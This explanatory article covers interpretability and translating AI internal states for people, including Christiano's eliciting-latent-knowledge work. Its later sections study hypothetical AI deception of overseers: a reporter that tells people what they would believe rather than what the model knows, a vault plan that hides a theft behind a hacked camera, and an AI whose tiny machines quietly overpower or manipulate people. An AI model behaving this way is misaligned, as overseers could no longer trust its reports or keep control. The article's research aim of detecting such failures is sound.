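# The human translation problem: making what AI systems compute comprehensible to people

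## What has to be translated between machines and people

The human translation problem is how to put what an AI system has computed into terms that people understand, without changing what it means. It arises because a system can reach correct results through internal states and concepts that none of its users share. Most work on it belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Philosophers of language considered closely related problems long before such systems existed.

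Eye doctors take colour photographs of the back of the eye to look for disease, and until recently they did not know that these photographs also reveal the patient's sex. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a program that could usually tell, and noted that clinicians knew of no difference between male and female retinas that would explain this. An earlier program by Poplin and colleagues, trained on about 1.8 million images, did better. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists its AUC as 0.97, which means that when given one male and one female eye chosen at random, the program rates the male eye as more likely to be male 97 times in 100.

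Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at the same task. In an earlier experiment, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs and asked which eye was male (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, 2023). The ophthalmologists chose correctly 51.6% of the time.

Researchers have tried to find out what the programs respond to with heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that contributed most to the prediction. The maps highlight the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the blood vessels. They don't show which features of the disc or vessels matter, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive. A doctor using such a program would usually get the right answer without knowing why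 it was right.

### Answer, written reasoning and internal state

"Understanding the system" can mean understanding its answer, its written reasoning or its internal state. The answer is the output, such as "male", a diagnosis or a chess move. Written reasoning is the text in which a language model (a program that produces text, such as ChatGPT) sets out steps towards its answer, and the retina programs don't produce any. The internal state is what the program computes on the way to its answer, and people need some vocabulary to describe it.

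A neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before it, much as a post office sorts letters by country, then town, then street, though the stages in a network are seldom so tidy. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the outputs improve. Phones typically use such a network to gather every photograph of one friend into an album.

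An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes one input. In the retina network of Delavari and colleagues, the last layer takes in 4,096 numbers and puts out two, one for "male" and one for "female". Anyone with the program can print all 4,096, but they have no labels to explain what they mean.

In Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), the interpretability researcher Been Kim, then at Google Brain, argues that people need concepts to understand a neural network. She recounts the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that these models are already highly interpretable because one can look up the value at every node. Kim replies that people don't communicate that way. They describe a photograph by saying that there is a dog with really puffy hair, not by giving the colour values of pixels 100 to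 200.

A concept is a way of grouping things or situations that a person or a model uses to predict, judge or act. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines it more narrowly as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to pick out birds. In practice, the paper counts something as a concept if whoever has it can teach it to someone else, who then does the task better.

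A concept belongs to a world-model (sometimes called an "ontology"), the whole set of states, concepts and rules with which a person or a machine represents the world. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of two world-models that differ. A child and an adult watch someone pour the same quantity of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child, whose world-model lacks the adult's concept of volume, believes that the tall glass holds more juice, so the two may find it hard to agree on a fair share. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) argues that people and AI systems likewise each build a picture of the world from their own position, and that these pictures do not automatically match.

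World-models also contain latent variables, which represent things assumed to exist but not directly observed. Another person's mood is an example. You observe a friend slam a door and answer in single words, and you infer a bad mood that explains both. Much of what people most want to ask a machine about is latent, such as whether a patient is in pain or a caller is lying.

Language models already write English, but what they compute between input and output still needs translating. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the company's model Claude as taking in words, turning them into long lists of numbers called activations, and then producing words. The model's written reasoning is also output. It may describe the activations that produced it, but its fluency is not evidence that it does. This is one reason researchers now train activation verbalizers, language models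 that describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences.

Rane and colleagues borrow an older argument for the same caution from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "one moment in the existence of a rabbit", and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. Correct use of a word therefore doesn't settle which concept it expresses.

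Taken to its limit, the argument would also cast doubt on whether other people mean what we do by the same English words. Rane and colleagues answer that people have good grounds for trusting one another's words. Two speakers may picture different apples, one red and sweet, the other green and tart, but similar bodies and similar experience of eating apples keep their meanings close enough. A machine lacks most of that common ground, though they allow that training on images together with text supplies a little of it. The argument therefore removes the usual reason for assuming that "apple" has its ordinary meaning in a language model's output, but it doesn't prove that the meaning is different.

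### Two overlapping sets

Kim's 2022 conference talk *Beyond interpretability*, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), set out a picture that later work on the subject keeps using. One circle, H, contains everything that people represent, and another, M, contains everything that machines represent. The circles partly overlap, creating three regions: shared concepts (M ∩ H), human-only concepts (H − M) and machine-only concepts (M − H).

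Chess provides examples of concepts that machines and people share. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. AIhub reports that Kim and her collaborators still found human chess concepts represented in its network, including whether a move puts the opponent in check.

Rane and colleagues use a fatal accident to illustrate a concept that only humans have. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the street away from a crosswalk. According to them, the car's software lacked the concept of crossing outside a crosswalk, which any human driver has.

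The standard example of the machine-only region is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, says that players can perhaps explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but still don't know how to generalise it. This describes well what it is like to lack a concept, but it is weaker as evidence that AlphaGo had one. Schut and colleagues note that superhuman play can also come from computing power alone, and a program that searches more continuations than a person can may find a surprising move without any new idea. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write only that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" there, which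 seems about right.

The circles also simplify what they represent. Hewitt and colleagues expect that most concepts in the overlap would, on careful inspection, differ between people and machines. They mention a single unit in an OpenAI network, named the "sentiment neuron" by its discoverers, whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Readers may take that name to cover everything people mean by "sentiment", but the researchers had found only a machine concept that partly overlaps with the human one. H is not a single set either. Kim remarks that two Koreans in one room will disagree about things, and she rules out that M and H will ever coincide.

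Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will not close by itself as models grow, even though models cover much more of human language and knowledge than they did a few years ago. In their view, the gap could well appear to narrow while machines are catching up with people, but a machine that goes on to exceed people does so by means that people don't yet have, so the machine-only region grows. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it assumes that superhuman results come from new concepts, which the case of move 37 leaves open.

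### Two directions

Translation from machine to person helps people understand what a system computes, while translation from person to machine lets them instruct it. To instruct a machine, someone tries to convey a concept, such as a safe answer or a tidy room, through a written request, labelled examples or ratings of the machine's output. Hewitt and colleagues treat the two directions as one communication problem, and John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), titled an essay *Alignment as Translation*.

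A translation failure in one direction causes problems in the other. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Suppose a park ranger connects this classifier to her cameras and asks for an alert whenever a wolf appears. She gets alerts about empty, snowy fields in January, and when the system reports no wolves in July, she takes the word in its ordinary sense and wrongly concludes that the pack has moved on. Until she can find out what the network groups under "wolf", she won't know to add photographs of wolves on grass, and her instruction will keep failing.

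Making machines comprehensible may require people to learn new concepts, as well as changes to the machines. Kim compares this to explaining the Korean word *Jeong* to a foreigner. *Jeong* is an affection stronger than liking but weaker than love, never romantic, that only grows with time. English has no synonym for it, so she would have to explain a good deal about Korean culture, and her listener would learn a new concept.

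### Three questions

Translating between machines and people raises three questions: whether a concept on one side has a match on the other, whether anyone can find the match, and whether a person can check it. Answering one does not answer the others, and the retina is an example of this.

It was unclear from the start whether what the network detects matches any concept people already have. The network might respond to something an ophthalmologist could name at once, such as the thickness of a blood vessel, or to a sum of thousands of faint differences that no language has a word for. In the second case, a translator would have to teach the concept before using it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for this purpose.

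Locating a match is hard because what a network has learned is spread across many layers, according to Quanta Magazine. Kim's tool, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), starts with a concept that a person proposes. For example, a doctor who suspects that a cancer-detecting network relies on "fused glands" collects about 20 pictures that show them. The tool finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to those pictures, and measures whether a shift in that direction makes the network more likely to classify an image as cancer. If a random direction has the same effect, the tool rejects the concept. The method only works when somebody has a concept to test, and nobody had one that might explain how a network identifies a person's sex from an image of the retina.

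Delavari and colleagues therefore studied heat maps, along with images that the network had altered to look more male or more female by its own standard, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up on another 400. Male eyes have longer blood vessels, with more branches and more nodes. The vessels cover more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc is darker. Ophthalmologists already had words for all of these features but had never connected them with sex.

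The match has not yet been fully checked, and a convincing heat map is weak evidence for it. Kim recalls that in 2018 she and her colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network, which reduced its predictions to noise, and got heat maps virtually indistinguishable from the originals. Delavari and colleagues used heat maps only as a source of guesses, then tested the results on people. After about 15 minutes of training, the ophthalmologists picked the male eye 65.9% of the time, and 31 people with no medical experience of retinas did just as well. That is a real gain, though far short of Poplin's 97 in 100, and the participants may have picked up cues beyond the five because the training included 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown. The statistical tests compared male eyes with female eyes, so they establish five facts about retinas but don't show which of the five, if any,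 the network uses.

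## What would count as a correct translation

We need a definition of a correct translation to decide whether those five facts about retinas translate anything the network computes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, proposed that a description is correct if it picks out the human version of the situation that the machine represents. Under a second definition, from 2025, a translation is correct if a person who reasons from it reaches the same conclusions as the machine.

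### Christiano's correspondence

Christiano writes a person's world-model as W = (S, P, Ω, O).

- S contains every trajectory, meaning every course of events that the person can picture. "A thief enters at noon, takes the diamond and leaves" is one.
- P gives each trajectory a probability. It covers how things start (cars are probably on the road, fish in the ocean) and how they continue (most objects obey Newton's laws).
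- Ω contains every possible observation, such as every video that a camera might record.
- O takes a trajectory and returns the observation it would produce.

The machine's world-model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Ω has no prime mark because the person and the machine watch the same video, but the other three components may differ. The machine might represent small parts that drift between objects where the person sees rigid objects. It might also sort plants without a category for trees.

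The correspondence c: S′ → S takes each machine trajectory to the human trajectory that describes the same events. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a diamond in a vault. The machine's model records what is at every position (x, y, z). The person's model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Here c finds the diamond's position in the machine's model and picks the value in the person's model that covers it.

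Christiano then defines the correct answer to a question q after an observation ω:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The formula is evaluated from the inside out. Suppose ω is a video of the diamond on its pedestal and q is the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

1. The condition O′(s′) = ω keeps only the machine trajectories that would have produced this video. In some, the diamond is on the pedestal. In others, a thief has taken it and taped a photograph of it over the lens.
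2. P′ gives the probabilities of the trajectories that remain. Say that the photograph gets 90%, because the shadows in the picture haven't moved all afternoon.
3. The correspondence c replaces each machine trajectory with its human counterpart, and where several share a counterpart, their probabilities add up. Thousands of trajectories that differ only in how the diamond lies in the thief's bag become a single one, "stolen", at 90%.
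4. Answer turns these probabilities into English, here "Probably not."

Christiano and colleagues call a system that answers this way a direct translator. They contrast it with a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude.

A correct translation can still be false, because IntendedAnswer repeats the machine's mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the system's own model makes most probable. A correct translation aims to be honest in this sense. Suppose a weather system has measurements of temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine. If it wrongly infers that a cloudy day is sunny, its honest answer is "sunny", although the truthful answer would be "cloudy".

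Christiano doesn't say how to find c, and he assumes that the human world-model is rich enough for c to make sense. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that people and the machine use the same variables, which makes c unnecessary. They acknowledge that this assumption is a limitation.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a single latent variable in one model must have a match in another. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. For two portions of the gas that are far apart, temperature meets two conditions. Either portion alone is enough to work it out (redundancy), and once it is known, one portion reveals nothing more about the other (mediation). Suppose a machine makes the same predictions about the two portions as a person does, and its own latent variables also account for everything that links them. Those variables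 must then determine anything the two portions have in common, including the temperature.

The converse also holds. If a human variable fails the redundancy condition, some machine could predict just as well with latent variables that don't determine it. Both results hold under small errors, which matters because few everyday variables meet the conditions exactly, and for some observations no variable does. The more serious restriction is that the person and the machine must predict the observations equally well, whereas people most want a translator for machines that predict better than they do.

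### Eight states, four descriptions

Even where c exists, it usually throws information away. Christiano mentions a machine that models bacteria for people who don't. Suppose a machine tracks Alice's health with three yes-or-no variables: whether bacteria are present in her lungs, whether she is coughing, and whether she is tired. All eight combinations are equally likely. The person's model has only coughing and tiredness, so c drops the bacteria variable. In the machine's model, Alice will have a fever tomorrow exactly when she is coughing today and bacteria are present.

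| State | Bacteria present | Coughing | Tired | Fever tomorrow (machine's model) | Translation of today's state | Chance of fever, judged from the translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | coughing, tired | 50% |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no | coughing, tired | 50% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | coughing, not tired | 50% |
| 4 | no | yes | no | no | coughing, not tired | 50% |
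| 5 | yes | no | yes | no | not coughing, tired | 0% |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | not coughing, tired | 0% |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no | not coughing, not tired | 0% |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | not coughing, not tired | 0% |

The eight states reduce to four descriptions, because states 1 and 2 become indistinguishable, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. In state 1, the machine's model makes a fever certain. A person who hears only that Alice is coughing and tired can't tell state 1 from state 2, and so can offer no better than even odds. Christiano notes that the effects of the bacteria look like noise to that person, part of the unpredictability of illness. In states 5 to 8, the lost variable makes no difference.

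Each of the four descriptions is true, so c contains no error. The person can also recover the certainty by asking, "Will Alice have a fever tomorrow?" Under IntendedAnswer, the machine forecasts in its own model and then translates the result. The person knows the word "fever", so the answer in state 1 is a plain yes. The even odds arise only when the machine translates today's state and the person does the forecasting.

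### Whether a correct translation is good enough

Christiano's test case is an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that no human concept covers. When c translates the opening stage of the plan, it leaves out the machines, as with the bacteria, so people seem to be in control. In fact, the machines could easily overpower them, and computers made of these machines are steering the future. People who ask whether they are in control may therefore get the wrong answer, even from a correct translator.

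He first expected this to be a severe problem, but later came to think, tentatively, that it probably isn't. He reasoned that events people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. If the tiny machines injure people or take over their factories, the human world-model can represent these events, and people can ask about them. Similarly, people can ask about Alice's fever without having the concept of bacteria.

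Effects inside people's brains are harder to ask about. The machines might, for example, slightly bias random-looking events in the brain so that people gradually choose to make more paperclips. Christiano replies that an AI that understands the bias can still report that these events, taken together, favour paperclips. People can understand that report without knowing how the machines work.

He also considers an AI that looks only a few weeks ahead, when the harm will take decades. He argues that if the AI built machines in order to cause that harm, it must be doing some abstract reasoning that connects the machines to the harm, and a translator can work on that reasoning. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either simulate them or reason about what they will do, so there is still something to translate. The argument doesn't cover an accident that no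 system foresaw, but no translation could have revealed such an accident.

Christiano and colleagues likewise require a translator to answer correctly only those questions that already have a clear meaning for people. They call this narrow elicitation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines influenced one of his neurons. "He picked at random" is an acceptable explanation, because people expect no explanation beyond chance. But if Alice asks for the capital of France, and a device that has replaced part of Bob's brain makes him say "Paris", then "he learned it in school" is plainly wrong. A translator has to distinguish the normal cause from a substitute that only looks normal.

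They admit that this standard can't distinguish noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand". They imagine a brilliant marketer who chooses a ten-second advertisement so carefully that a viewer decides, five years later, to devote his time to paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the viewer, and by the end he approves of the consequences, so asking about them doesn't help.

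Their best guess at a remedy is to compare the viewer with versions of himself who might have seen other advertisements. He has no strong preference among the advertisements at the start, and almost all the other versions end up thinking the paperclips are a bad idea, so the one enthusiast stands out. They also say the remedy could fail if, for example, people slowly went mad in any air but the kind they are used to. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them, so it would need another rule favouring the conditions people are adapted to.

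Christiano makes his reply conditional on people being otherwise competitive with their AI. Roughly, the AI that people can direct must be as good at planning and acquiring resources as any system that works against them. It can expose the advertisement only if it knows about the marketer and can work out, as the marketer did, what the alternatives would have done. Christiano also expects people to find out about the tiny machines eventually and to leave hard judgements to their better-informed future selves, but that is little use if a rival takes control first. His reply therefore seems convincing for harms that people would recognise and that arrive while they can still act. It is much weaker for slow changes to people's judgement, because they would need that judgement to recognise the harm.

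### Translating before or after reasoning

The second definition would not accept the plain "yes" about Alice's fever, because the person can't reach it independently. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, write m for the machine's rule for getting from an input to a result, h for the person's rule and τ (tau) for a translation of both inputs and results. The machine's rule is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

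τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Translating the result of the machine's reasoning should give the same answer as translating first and having a person do the reasoning. The paper calls this requirement inference equivariance.

In Alice's case, let τ be the correspondence c for today's state, and let "fever" translate as "fever". States 1 and 2 both reach the person as "coughing, tired", but the machine's rule gives a fever in only one of them, so any yes-or-no answer the person's rule gives for that description is wrong in one of the two states. The same is true of states 3 and 4. The best yes-or-no rule therefore agrees with the machine in six states out of eight. If the person says "even odds" instead, the person and the machine disagree in all four coughing states, because the machine's answer is always definite. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call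 the machine's rule partially interpretable to this person.

The same translation may be adequate for another question, such as whether Alice stays home from work. If she stays home exactly when she is both coughing and tired, the person can work out the machine's answer in all eight states, even though the translation leaves out the bacteria.

Mutual information measures this difference as the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The machine's full state carries 0.81 bits about tomorrow's fever and 0.81 bits about whether Alice stays home. The translation keeps only 0.31 bits about the fever but all 0.81 about staying home. Barbiero and colleagues ask for a smaller set of variables that keeps nearly all the information relevant to the task. By that standard, c is good for predicting absences from work and poor for predicting fevers.

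They need the smaller set because checking every input quickly becomes impossible. Eight states fit in a table, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2 to the power of 100 possible states, or about 10 to the power of 30. That is too many for anyone to check, although the paper is wrong that it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10 to the power of 80.

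Agreement in every state doesn't prove that the translation is right. Suppose a translator reports "tired" exactly when bacteria are present, regardless of whether Alice is tired. A person who believes that a cough with tiredness leads to fever will predict fever correctly in all eight states, even though the translator is wrong about Alice's tiredness in states 2, 3, 6 and 7. With the correct translation, the same person would predict correctly in only six states.

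*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a test of whether a proposed algorithm matches what a network computes. If someone changes a value inside the network and the matching value in the algorithm, both results must change in the same way. An alignment map determines which values match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A good score may therefore come from the complexity of the map rather than from a similarity between the algorithm and the network's computation. The paper suggests restricting the map to linear functions where there is reason to think the network encodes things linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against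 its complexity.

Barbiero and colleagues exclude the bad translator with a separate requirement. They call a translation "sound" only if a label and its translation apply to the same objects. Translating "red" as the Latin *rubrum* is sound because both words apply to the same things, but translating it as *unum* ("one") is not. In the table, "bacteria present" applies to states 1, 3, 5 and 7, while "tired" applies to 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the bad translator is unsound. No combination of "coughing" and "tired" applies to exactly states 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the person would need a new word.

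Checking soundness requires knowing which objects a label applies to, and the available data may not show this. The paper describes a system whose Latin labels for zero and one have swapped meanings, although its answers about which numbers are even still translate correctly. It concludes that when several translations fit the data equally well, choosing the right one takes additional information. A year later, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, from the same group (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), says more explicitly that a person's ability to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)". It adds three further conditions, one of which is that the model's variables mean the same thing as the person's.

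### Whose world-model

Christiano's definition requires the translation to preserve meaning, but people may still have to take the machine's forecasts on trust. Inference equivariance requires that people can reach the forecasts themselves, but it also needs soundness to stop the words from changing their meaning. A translation that preserves meaning may be enough for a patient who wants to know whether she'll be well enough to travel. Her doctor also needs to be able to reach the forecast independently, in order to notice when the machine's reasoning goes wrong.

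Both definitions take the human world-model as given. Christiano writes W for "the human", while Barbiero and colleagues assume a known set of mental models that the user can hold. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes the user's limits explicit and requires reasoning that a person with those limits could carry out, but someone still has to choose the person. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) illustrates why the choice matters by modeling communication as a linear map from one agent's concepts to another's. The recipient loses whatever the map sends to zero, which is called its null space. The bacteria are in the null space for the person in the table but not for a doctor, who would predict all of Alice's fevers.

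Choosing the user also affects what researchers look for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a definition based on what people find interpretable may lead researchers to overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour but doesn't suit human readers. In the table, for example, someone who tests the translation only on absences from work gets a perfect score and never learns that the machine represents bacteria. The paper also criticises the 2026 definition for not explaining how breaking its conditions would make existing interpretability methods fail.

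The chosen world-model may also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI whose model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is these people's only explanation for such a pattern, the AI should tell them that miasma was present, because the word refers, however badly, to whatever really causes the pattern. A modern doctor who asked the same AI about the party should be told about a virus. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, "miasma" would be the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues regard cases where people's world-model is wrong as a problem for philosophy and don't want to judge translators by them.

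Sometimes even a fixed world-model has nothing that correctly matches what the machine represents. Christiano imagines that Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that won't make her ill, and asks whether c should round this to "sick" or "not sick". He suspects a good translator would instead say something about the bacteria, even if it couldn't explain its whole model. He doesn't think safety requires this, but it makes him doubt whether a translator should aim for c at all.

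## Why training on human judgements can produce the wrong translation

Someone who accepts c as the target despite these doubts still has to train a system to apply it. The obvious way is to ask the system questions, have people mark the answers, and adjust the system until the marks are good. In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues described how this could go wrong. They use "eliciting latent knowledge" to mean getting a system to report what it represents about things that people can't see for themselves.

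In this thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's video so far and a plan, which is a list of actions the AI could take, and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many plans, people judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too intricate for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond while a hacked camera still shows it in place gets as good a rating as a plan that stops the thief, so the search doesn't favour the plan that protects the diamond.

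The predictor's forecast is accurate in both cases. In the second, it forecasts a picture of a diamond because its internal state represents the hacked camera, so that state already contains the information people need. To extract it, Christiano and colleagues attach a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

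### Two reporters with the same marks

Christiano writes the answers of a reporter that has learned the wrong thing as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

A reporter that follows the correct formula, IntendedAnswer, is a direct translator. It works out what probably happened in the machine's model and translates the result with c. The formula here has P and O without prime marks and omits c. A reporter that follows it is a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video ω and puts that belief into English.

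In one example, a camera films a room and the question is "Is there a cat in the room?" The training set has 1,000 scenes from a working camera, 500 with a cat and 500 without. The direct translator checks whether the machine's model contains a cat. The human simulator works out whether a person watching the video would see a cat. They give the same answer in all 1,000 scenes.

Then someone hacks the camera and plays a loop of a cat while the room is empty. The owner believes that of every 1,000 times she sees a video like this one, 999 involve a real cat and one involves a hacked camera. The simulator's answer is therefore "cat, 99.9%".

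The machine's model starts from the same odds, 999 to 1 in favour of a real cat, but it also represents the fine grain of the picture, which repeats exactly every 40 seconds. Suppose the grain always repeats like this in a loop, but does so in only one in a million recordings from a working camera. The odds of a real cat are then 999 to 1,000,000, a probability of about 0.1%, so the direct translator's answer is "no cat".

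| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | The owner's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, working camera (500 training scenes) | cat | cat | cat |
| No cat, working camera (500 training scenes) | no cat | no cat | no cat |
| No cat, faked video (not in training) | no cat | cat, 99.9% | cat |

Training can't separate the two reporters because it uses only their marks, which are identical. Moving the faked scene into the training set would make things worse, because the owner would label it "cat" and the direct translator would lose a mark for being right. The owner's ordinary mistakes have the same effect. If she mistakes a cushion for a cat in three of the 1,000 scenes, the simulator copies her and scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 997.

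This problem remains even when the judges are careful and consistent. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples of a task at which language models are much better than people. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but on the 100 test examples only 60% were correct. A model prompted with the annotators' labels performed below its full ability.

Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into two theorems. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the marks might come from another program instead of a person. The first theorem applies when evaluators make mistakes during training in a pattern that a system can learn. In that case, every system that earns the best possible marks under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.

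The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favour one system over another when both do equally well, it may still produce the simulator. For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or incorrect and get every one right. Her labels wouldn't determine whether the system later reports a bug she would miss or calls the code correct, as she would.

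The proofs assume that people and the machine use the same variables, so the problem doesn't depend on a difference in concepts. But the second theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely this is. Real training methods tend to find some systems more readily than others with equal marks, so it matters which of the two reporters is easier to learn.

Christiano fears that the simulator is simpler, because HumanAnswer needs only the person's model, whereas IntendedAnswer also needs c, which might be very complicated. Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator at first seems simpler. A simulator needs the person's entire model to answer even one question, while a translator that only answers questions about cats needs only the entry for "cat", so a penalty on complexity might be enough to favour the translator.

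The person's model stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the entry for "cat" may get longer. The entry could be short if the predictor represents solid objects, but if it represents atoms, the entry has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a cat, and at some point it becomes longer than the person's entire model. Christiano doesn't regard this argument as solid. The machine's model and c together nearly determine the person's model, so learning c might save most of the effort of learning the person's model.

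### Attempts to tell them apart

Christiano and colleagues test remedies in a kind of game, where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. One such case, however unlikely, defeats the method. The counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

One remedy is to get the labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. A trusted human operator runs the vault and tries to fool the observers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the scene "stolen", so training penalises a reporter that imitates the observer.

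The breaker replies with a better simulator, one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It catches every trick a human operator could devise, so it gets a perfect score. Later the guard exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. None of the 100 checks covers it, and the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe. The builder can have AI assistants teach people more science, so that the operator can devise more sophisticated tricks. But training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one that can also explain it to people, so with the same amount of compute, the guard could stay ahead of the operator.

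Another remedy is to penalise the reporter for relying on late steps in the predictor's computation. Suppose the predictor works through events in order, reaching the theft at step 40 and the final video at step 100. A direct translator can answer at step 40, but a simulator needs the video, because the thief might leave a clue that people would notice. The penalty should therefore favour the translator.

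This fails if the thief is more careful. He hacks the camera at step 20 and will take the diamond at step 40 only if he is certain that nobody can find out. By step 20 it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so can therefore answer at step 20, before the direct translator. Its answer is wrong if the thief then takes the diamond.

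Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing the reporter's answers across scenes. If two scenes are almost identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could spot it, the difference is suspicious. A bad reporter could avoid this by working out which set of answers would look consistent to people. They argue that it could do so with little computation, but call this argument "very far from watertight". Approaches that penalise computation seem to them among the more promising in the report. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

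A related idea of Christiano's uses changes to a scene. Let t be a change described in ordinary language, such as "the camera turns a little to the left". Write f(t, s) for what this change does to a state in the person's model, and f′(t, s′) for what it does in the machine's. A correct c should satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Making a change in the machine's model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the same change in the person's model.

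The faked cat shows why this might help. The wrong map, which Christiano calls c*, translates by way of the video, so it sends the faked scene to "real cat in the middle of the picture". If the camera then turns to the left, the cat moves to the right of the picture in the person's model. In the machine's model the picture stays the same, because the loop keeps playing, so c* still gives "real cat in the middle". This mismatch shows that c* is wrong. The correct map, c, sends the faked scene to "hacked camera", and in both models a hacked camera that has turned a little shows the same loop as before, so the results match.

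Christiano couldn't make this work, because the test needs f′ and nobody has a list of which numbers in the machine's model change when a camera turns. Training therefore has to learn f′ too, and the easiest way to learn it is through the video. The learned f′ could treat "the camera turns left" as a move to whichever machine state produces the video a person would expect after such a turn. Turning the camera would then take the faked scene to one where the cat appears on the right. Then c* gives "real cat on the right", both sides agree, and the wrong map passes the test.

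He also thought of treating two machine states as neighbours if they differ in only a few bits. A correct map should send neighbours to similar human states, while c* switches from "real cat" to "hacked camera" as soon as the hacking becomes visible. But this assumes that small changes in the bits correspond to small changes in the world, an assumption he considers brittle.

### A judge who can't read the original

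In another of Christiano's examples, a language model has read a great deal of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but no text appears in both and nobody speaks both. The model writes each fluently, so it plausibly has what it needs to translate. The people marking its translations read only English, so they can judge whether a sentence is grammatical and sounds like something a Klingon might say, but not whether it matches the original. They may well give full marks to a war speech when the original is a recipe.

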